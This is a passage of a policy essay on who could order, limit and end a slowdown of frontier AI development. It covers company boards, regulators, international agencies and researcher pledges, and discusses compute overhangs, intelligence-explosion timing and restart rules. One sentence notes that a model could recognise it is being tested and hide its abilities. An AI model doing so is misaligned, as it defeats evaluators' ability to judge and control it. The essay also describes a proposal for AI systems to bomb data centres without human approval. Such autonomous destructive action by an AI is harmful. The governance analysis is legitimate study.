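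This is most plausible for practices that place little burden on companies. A company that paused for a long time could lose its lead, and companies have made enormous commitments on the assumption that they will keep growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate from the news site The Information that Anthropic's compute agreements in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion.

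In its June blueprint, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the overall pace of AI development "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

A board of directors could in principle restrain executives who want to race. Anthropic, for example, created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to choose most of the directors. But OpenAI's experience shows how weak a board can be. In November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Altman on a Friday, accusing him of a lack of candour. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had clear legal authority but couldn't run the company without its staff, and on Tuesday it agreed to Altman's return.

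Company leaders are therefore well placed to order an emergency stop but poorly placed to decide how long it should last.

### The Hassabis standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the stockbrokers it polices and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

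The new body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would provide most of its funding. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

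This plan has unusually broad support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both praised it and that even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing in July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

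An industry body could pay enough to hire good engineers and change its tests faster than a government agency can change its rules. It might also make a joint slowdown safer under antitrust law. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that the SEC's supervision ruled out antitrust claims over certain practices in share sales. But Congress would probably have to give the SEC authority over AI before companies could rely on that ruling.

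FINRA's record is the main reason for doubt. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm counted at least 13 that qualified.

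An AI body could depend on its members even more than FINRA does. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, while the United States has only about five frontier AI companies. If one of them threatened to stop paying, a large part of the body's budget could be at risk. Independent board members and compulsory fees would help, though the body would still rely on the companies for much of its expertise.

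The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts starting with voluntary rules for practical reasons, but wants a clear plan for making them mandatory, along with independent audits. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that G7 leaders accept a proposal from AI companies only if governments and civil society help set the standards and someone can enforce them.

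Mandatory tests before release would still come too late for a model that a company uses only for its own research. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, apart from wanting to sell in the United States. Kahn points out that a foreign government could build a dangerous model for its military without caring about the American market.

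The body would need legal power over training and internal use to control a slowdown, but Hassabis doesn't propose giving it that power. Without it, the body could design the tests, but someone else would order any slowdown.

### A president or security agency

A president can act quickly. In June, a Commerce Department directive reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take a model down. The federal government also has classified intelligence and specialists in weapons and cyberattacks that no company can match. And because voters choose the president, a presidential order has more legitimacy than a company's decision.

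Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reports Trump's view that AI needs no guardrail other than a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A slowdown would then depend on what one person believes. Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, so he would be unlikely to order a slowdown to prevent one. A different president might order a slowdown too readily.

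Presidents also have reasons to race. A president who fears falling behind China may ignore the same warnings as an executive who fears losing customers.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more that officials could misuse their power by shutting down models that produce content they dislike. It thinks the government's recent treatment of Anthropic shows how arbitrary such decisions can be. It argues that officials should have to convince a judge before shutting down a model, with a faster process for emergencies.

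One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal thinks the National Security Agency is best suited to regulate frontier AI, but objects to giving it that role because it already has so much power to monitor people.

Political control can also drive away the experts needed by whoever holds the power. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who got the job, resigned after about three months. If experience at a frontier company disqualifies someone from leading the government's main AI testing body, that body will have trouble finding people who understand the models.

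Elections are too slow to correct a bad presidential order, and courts may take months. A president is therefore better suited to ordering a stop of days or weeks than to controlling the pace of AI over several years.

### A regulator created by Congress

Congress could give a new agency power over how companies train AI models and use them internally, which existing law mostly leaves to the companies. The agency could send inspectors, publish its rules in advance and defend its decisions in court. Its authority would come from a public vote in Congress rather than from an agreement among companies.

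Amodei wants such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes his promise to make his legislative proposals "one of my top priorities as Anthropic's CEO".

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of these proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says its lobbyists have promoted only one bill, an October draft that would have let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. A model that could automate AI research might not meet that standard, because the harm might come from a successor that nobody has built yet.

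Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think approving models one at a time can't work, because nobody knows how to judge reliably what a model might do. They fear "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue dangerous work but can now point to official approval.

The Cato Institute has the opposite fear, that the government could "shut down a model owned or developed by a company it does not like". It wants clear criteria and thinks the government should have to prove its case.

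If Westover and Sheffield are right about how little anyone can prove, whoever has the burden of proof will lose most cases. Congress would therefore decide most cases in advance when it wrote the law and assigned that burden.

A new agency also needs skills that a law can't supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for listing duties without saying what must be in place before anyone can carry them out. For example, companies can't produce comparable safety reports until there is an agreed way to measure the risks. Congress could save time by using an existing regulator, as New York did when it put its AI oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

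The political prospects are mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But Trump could veto a bill, and some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' influence. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

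Congress could instead order a slowdown itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until there are comprehensive federal rules. An order from Congress would have more legitimacy than one from an agency. But members of Congress can't examine each new model or adjust a limit every month, so they would still need a regulator to decide what counts as superintelligent and to enforce the ban.

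### Private assessors and insurers

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's claim that everyone at the frontier now agrees "that third parties should test out AI systems". A government could go further by licensing private assessors and requiring companies to get a certificate from one of them before training a model or using it for research. Several assessors could work at the same time, and they could pay specialists more than a government agency can.

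But companies have an incentive to choose lenient assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, rating agencies gave top marks to many risky mortgage investments while collecting fees from the banks that issued them. Anthropic's June proposal tries to avoid this problem, according to The Decoder. Evaluators would have no financial ties to the company they examined, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing a lenient one.

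A tax on all frontier companies could fund the assessors. Even so, a private assessor that refused to issue a certificate would be using a public power to stop someone else's work. The process would be more legitimate if the assessor reported its findings and a public official made the final decision.

Insurers could also slow companies down by charging more for dangerous work or refusing to cover it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal mentions a plan by Trout, Kvist and Dattani for a mutual insurer that the AI companies would own together and that would enforce safety standards. Each company would have a financial reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents. If the law also required insurance for frontier training, a company that was refused cover could not legally train frontier models.

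An insurer would be much better at pricing a break-in than a catastrophe, because it never pays out more than the policy limit. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion of damage and there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster at least that costly. The insurer's expected cost is:

1% × $10 billion = $100 million a year

The result is the same whether the disaster would cost $10 billion or kill everyone. The companies would also own the insurer, so they could agree on lower standards if they all wanted to move faster.

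### One national or allied project

A government could end the race between its own companies by merging their frontier work into one project, which a single order could then stop.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, describes how to design such a project so that it can be stopped, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over new training runs. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and teams would have to present a safety case before each new stage.

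She also suggests a version of CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical information took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues for a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield thinks it could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by one country or a large technology company. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He also expected training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. That prediction looks weaker now that Anthropic, founded in 2021, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute.

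The main objection to either version is that the same organisation would build the models, check them and decide when to stop. Its leaders might also see winning as the project's only purpose. The US congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 wanted the US to reach human-level AI first. A board could restrain the leaders, but a president who controlled the project would have a strong reason to influence the board.

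Allies would make abuse harder if they could veto important decisions. But they would have to agree on where to keep the models, who could use them and who would pay, so an allied project would take longer to set up. A project that failed to slow down would leave one group in control of the world's most capable AI. A regulator could stop private projects without creating that danger.

### An international agency

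An international agency could cover both American and Chinese developers, which would answer the objection that a slowdown in one country only helps its rivals. Belfield proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National AI safety institutes would first run joint evaluations. Governments would then agree on safeguards, check whether countries complied and try out inspections of data centres.

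A separate agreement on chips would give countries a reason to join, because a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Belfield thinks this could work because few companies can make the necessary parts. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of nuclear equipment under international controls has between 6 and 59.

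He concedes that building these institutions could take years or decades. Nuclear diplomacy was also slow. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in 1953, but the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't start work until 1957 and gained broad inspection powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

The IAEA also can't force a country to stop. Its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI agency followed the same procedure, either of the two leading AI powers could block action against itself.

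A rule that automatically denied chips to violators would avoid the veto. But the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, so China might see the agency as an American tool. ITPro notes that China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one under American leadership. An import ban would also leave a country with the chips it already had.

In the near future, an international agency would be more useful for running inspections and common tests than for issuing orders. National governments could then slow their own companies with more confidence that other governments were doing the same.

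### Researchers who refuse to work

Researchers could slow AI by refusing to do capability research. They don't need a new law to do this, and some may know about a dangerous model before their executives do.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a cord on Toyota's production lines that any worker can pull to stop the whole factory, without fear of punishment. A single AI researcher usually has much less power. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", but the company finished training another model that month or the next.

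A large group of employees could have more influence, as OpenAI's employees showed when they forced the board to bring Altman back. But it's much harder to get people to refuse work than to sign a letter. Even at Anthropic, only about a tenth of employees signed the July letter on its first evening. Many employees also own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

A conditional pledge would reduce researchers' fear of acting alone. They could promise to stop capability research if AI passed an agreed threshold and the government failed to act. The pledge would become binding only once enough people had signed, say half the researchers at each leading company. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until then, so nobody would have to risk their job for a protest too small to work.

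Biologists set a partial precedent in 1974, when a group of leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain genetic engineering experiments because of possible dangers. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. But most of those scientists worked at universities rather than for a few competing companies. Persuading AI researchers in the United States and China to stop together would be much harder today.

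Nobody elected AI researchers to decide how fast AI develops. That matters less if they only withhold their own work, since they have the right to quit and others can replace them. The problem would be more serious if a few hundred researchers could stop the industry and demand whatever they wanted in return. Researchers would also lose this power once models could do research without them, so a pledge to withhold work would have to take effect before then.

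### What happens after a discovery on a Friday

Suppose an American company discovers at 5 p.m. on a Friday that its new model can run AI research unaided. The model can choose experiments, carry them out and use the results to improve its successor. It hasn't caused any harm, and the company has no plans to release it.

By 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later, 10,000 copies working at human speed could do the equivalent of 320 years of full-time human research:

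10,000 × 64 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 320 years

Much of that effort might be wasted if the company didn't have enough chips to test the models' ideas. But a holder that takes a week to respond could still miss a lot. The table assumes that each proposed body already exists.

| Holder | By Monday | Within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Learn of the result from staff and can block the model from research | Can continue the block, but risk losing their lead |
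| Industry standards body | Probably knows nothing, because no release is planned | Can arrange a slowdown if the company tells it and rivals agree |
| President or security agency | Can restrict foreign access within hours, if someone passes on the news | Has to defend any wider order in court |
| Regulator created by Congress | Can order a stop if the company has to report at once | Can study the model and ask a judge to extend the stop |
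| Private assessors | May see the result from inside the company | Can publish a warning or refuse a certificate |
| Insurer | Probably knows nothing | Can raise its price or refuse cover |
| National or allied project | Board can learn of the result and order a pause | Can keep all the project's frontier work on hold |
| International agency | Probably knows nothing | Can inspect if the government allows it |
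| Researchers | Some know first and can refuse to work | Lose influence if the model can replace them |

Many outside holders couldn't act by Monday because they wouldn't know about the model. Anthropic's June proposal, for example, would require companies to report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. The discovery isn't a security incident, so a regulator might not hear about it until the next risk report.

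Even a much shorter deadline might be too long. US public companies must report material cyber incidents within four business days. If that deadline applied here, the regulator would get the news on Thursday. A law would have to require a report on the day of the discovery, and the agency would need someone on duty to read it.

A law could also make the first stop automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by an amount set in advance, so nobody has to decide whether to stop during a panic. Similarly, the law could require a company to keep any model that can run research unaided out of its research systems until a regulator had examined it. The company's leaders would carry out the stop on Friday evening, and an embedded evaluator could check over the weekend that they had done so.

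The regulator would then need to look at other companies. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival could reach the same point while the first company waited. If the rule applied only to the company that reported the discovery, that company would have a strong reason not to report the next one.

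## Preventing abuse of the power and ending a slowdown

Whoever can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a harmless one or let a dangerous one continue. A law that creates this power therefore needs to limit its holder as well as the companies, and to set rules for restarting training.

### How a holder could misuse the power

An official who disliked a company could call its models dangerous and leave a rival's similar models alone. Nobody has shown that this happened in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But outsiders can't rule it out, because the department published neither its order nor a specific national-security finding. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

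A government could also exempt its own projects. Military and intelligence agencies can most easily justify secrecy, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think these agencies' systems are the most likely to cause irreversible harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an agency classify the contents of its decision records but not their existence. Legislators could refuse to fund any programme without such records, though this wouldn't help with programmes they didn't know about.

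During a ban on releases, whoever holds the power to slow AI might keep the strongest models for itself. The Institute for Progress warns that a wide gap between a company's internal and public models could give the company great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. A government with special access would gain the same advantages. One safeguard would be to let a security agency test a restricted model but not use it in operations.

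Even if whoever holds the power to slow or redirect AI development uses it honestly, established companies could benefit, because they can more easily afford the fixed costs of inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared inspection services for smaller developers, and say that supervised companies must not write the rules.

Inspectors could also spy on customers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems. The plan guarantees that companies will keep no record of consumers' requests, but only on 100,000 top-end chips worldwide. It would allow up to 100 billion chips without that guarantee. The project replied that surveillance would be worse in most of the other futures it considered, and that the plan would still work with much more private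 use. It has also suggested using AI systems as auditors, because people can erase an AI's memory after an inspection. That would protect customers only if someone independent controlled what the auditor reported before its memory was erased.

### Numerical rules and judgments of risk

Whoever holds the power to slow AI development has less room for favouritism if the law gives them a number to enforce. A company might still bribe officials to overlook a violation of the proposed compute floors, but the AI Futures Project thinks this would be easier to catch, since records would show whether the company had met the 70% minimum. Bias would be much harder to prove if an assessor called a dangerous project safe.

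However, officials can enforce equal rules unequally. If 1% of a company's compute records are false, an inspector who checks 300 random entries has a 95% chance of finding one, but an inspector who checks only 30 has a 26% chance:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

An official could help a favoured company just by sending fewer inspectors. A law could make this harder by fixing the sample size and requiring the regulator to publish how many checks it made at each company.

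Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". Someone still has to decide what to count and where to set the limit. For example, a cap just below the size of one company's next training run would formally apply to everyone, but at first it would stop only that company.

Numbers also reflect the danger less well than judgments of risk do, because a company with excellent monitoring would face the same floor as a company with none. Judgments can account for such differences, and using several assessors would make it harder for one of them to favour or punish a company. Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.7%, 0.8%, 0.9%, 1% and 5%. The average is 1.68%, which would break a 1% limit, but the median is 0.9%. Using the median protects the company from one hostile assessor, but it also means ignoring an assessor who has noticed a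 danger the others missed. A regulator that used the median should at least have to publish the outlying estimate and respond to it.

Numerical rules seem better for long-lasting restrictions, because favouritism does more damage the longer it continues. Assessors could have the power to tighten one company's limits for a few weeks, but a longer change would have to apply to every company with the same problem.

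### Dividing the work

American aviation already separates investigation from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft, and courts can review its orders. In 1974, Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, so that it could criticise the FAA freely.

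A law on AI could divide the work in a similar way:

- A technical body measures what models can do and publishes its findings.
- An accountable official or agency uses those findings to order a slowdown.
- Independent evaluators check whether companies and government projects obey.
- A court hears appeals, and the legislature votes on long extensions.

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to do the measuring. CAISI would advise senior officials directly, but political leaders would decide whether to move resources away from AI research, because the institute thinks only they have the legitimacy to make that decision.

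But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the June order, so the same cabinet secretary could influence both the measurement and the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. CAISI would need similar protection, and its director would need a fixed term.

Dividing the work also gives each body an excuse to wait for the others. A deadline for each step would help, as would a rule for what happens when a body misses one.

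### Expiry, appeal and failure to act

It should be easy to order a short stop but hard to extend it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that even junior technical staff in a government project should be able to halt a training run. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only an independent body extend an emergency stop. The table adapts these ideas to a national law, with illustrative time limits.

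| Length of the stop | Who has to agree | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | The regulator's duty officer | A credible warning |
| Up to 60 days | An independent board | Published findings and the company's reply |
| Up to a year | A judge | Evidence that the danger remains |
| More than a year | The legislature | A public vote |

An expiry date does little if whoever issued the order can also renew it. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have kept renewing the one declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it.

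A slowdown can also expire while people still need it, perhaps because legislators are deadlocked over renewing it. To reduce that danger, the law could replace an expired pause with a milder limit, such as a compute floor, instead of allowing unrestricted research.

A company should be able to appeal a stop order within days, but the order would have to stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise, the company might finish training before the judge ruled. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the supervisor to publish every override with a name and a reason. The judge could see secret evidence, but the public should at least know that an order exists, whom it covers and when it expires.

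A holder of this power can also do harm by never using it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that someone else can review them.

Courts are usually too slow to correct this. In 1999, campaigners asked the US environmental regulator to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. It refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court didn't find the regulator's reasons inadequate until 2007.

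A deadline for responding could work faster. The Transportation Secretary must answer each of the crash investigators' recommendations in writing within 90 days. For AI, a short stop could begin automatically if the holder of the power didn't answer an evaluator's formal warning within, say, a day. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, by contrast, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its testing deadline. An automatic stop would give evaluators considerable power, so it should last only a few days and they should have to publish their reasons.

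### Why progress could jump when a slowdown ends

During a slowdown, companies can build up a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power or research that allows a sudden jump afterwards. It develops in four steps:

1. A rule limits research, but companies keep buying chips.
2. Researchers find better methods that they can't yet use in a large training run.
3. The rule ends, and companies move chips to research and apply the saved methods.
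4. AI advances faster than it would have at the same level of capability without the slowdown, so evaluators have less time to study each new model.

In this hypothetical example, a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research. A regulator cuts the research share to 10% for two years, while the company's total compute doubles every year. The speeds follow the square-root rule, exclude the effect of any saved methods, and compare progress at the same level of capability.

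| Time | Total compute | Research compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| First day | 100 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Last day | 400 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Day after, with 60% for research | 400 | 240 | 2 |

When the slowdown ends, progress immediately becomes almost two and a half times as fast. A stage that would have taken 12 months before the slowdown now takes six. Without the slowdown, the company would have had the same 400 units by this date, but it would have gone through this stage earlier, with fewer chips.

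The regulator could instead raise the limit gradually. To return to the original speed, it would allow 60 units for research, which is now only 15% of the company's compute. It could then pause between increases while evaluators studied the latest models.

Using the spare chips for inference would keep them useful, but it wouldn't remove the overhang. The company could later switch the chips back to research and use the revenue from customers to buy more. A limit on how many chips a company may switch back each month would make the change slower and easier to notice.

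### The agreed destruction of compute

Plan A could create a much larger overhang. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

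Under the square-root rule, a tenfold increase in compute raises the speed only 3.2 times. The same explosion would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, which still leaves governments very little time to respond.

Plan A also makes research public, and an international body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies could do this as they acquired enough chips.

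Under the plan, if either the United States or China broke the deal, the other would disable and destroy its data centres. To make this possible, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running, which the other would stop sending after a breach.

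Forethought doubts that this would work. A country might take days to detect a violation, and by then the violator could have copied its new model elsewhere. The violator might also defend its data centres or disable the shutdown system.

Forethought worries most that if one country cheated, the other wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Each country would still have some older chips in storage, but the United States would have far more, so its lead in compute would grow from less than twofold to tenfold. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

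A country might also use the threat for other purposes. The critique of Plan A suggests that China might destroy both sides' chips if its economy depended on them less than the American economy did. It adds that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

The critique also finds no agreed way to settle disputes before countries resort to destruction. In one part of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other over a new training method. The AI Futures Project replies that this loose arrangement is much better than no deal, and says it would welcome a better structure. A set of smaller penalties would be a good start. For example, a country could shut down one of its rival's data centres for a week while inspectors investigated. Leaders are more likely to carry out that threat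 than one that would wreck both economies.

Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could cause enormous damage before anyone could intervene.

Forethought's other proposal is to stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. That would leave less compute for a sudden race, and governments could allow more chips later if needed, which would be much easier than destroying chips that people already depend on. But better software can leak to secret projects, and adding compute may be a safer way to make AI more capable, because developers could run large models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought leans towards starting with software but isn't sure which approach is safer.

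The choice depends partly on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. If a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

### Deciding when to restart

The simplest way to end a slowdown is to set the end date in advance. Companies can plan for it, and whoever has the power to slow development can't quietly prolong the restriction. But the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could prepare to start their largest training runs the day the restriction ends.

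Requiring a safety case makes the restart depend on evidence. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams present one, including a plan for emergencies, to the project's board before they resume training. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each new stage of development. She concedes that nobody may be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before companies can train them. If so, a pause that requires one might never end. A model could also recognise that it is being tested and hide its abilities, so a convincing safety case could still be wrong.

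Developers and regulators may also be tempted to change the standard once they see the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues would prevent this by fixing the conditions in advance, much as medical researchers record what will count as success before a trial begins.

Requiring outside approval to end a slowdown prevents a company from deciding for itself whether it can restart. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the American aviation regulator kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, until it had approved new software and pilot training. But the same regulator had originally let Boeing check much of its own work. An AI regulator could also be too close to the companies. Or it could be too cautious, because people would blame the official who approved a restart that went badly, but few would notice an unnecessary month of delay.

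The regulator could also favour a company by approving it first, since a few weeks' head start matters in a close race. Making every company wait until all were ready would avoid this, but the most careful company would be held up by the least careful. A fixed deadline for deciding each application would limit favouritism without making a safe company wait for its rivals.

A good restart procedure would use all three conditions. The date would force a decision, the safety case would provide the evidence, and an outside body would judge that evidence. The company could then resume in stages, starting with small experiments and ending with the largest training runs. Anthropic's two withdrawn models came back in stages, but Perez notes that current AI laws almost entirely neglect this kind of restart.

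Evaluators would test the models after each stage, and if they found a serious problem, the company would go back a stage. If the outside body hadn't decided by that date, the existing limits could continue for another 30 days. After that, only a vote of the legislature could extend them.
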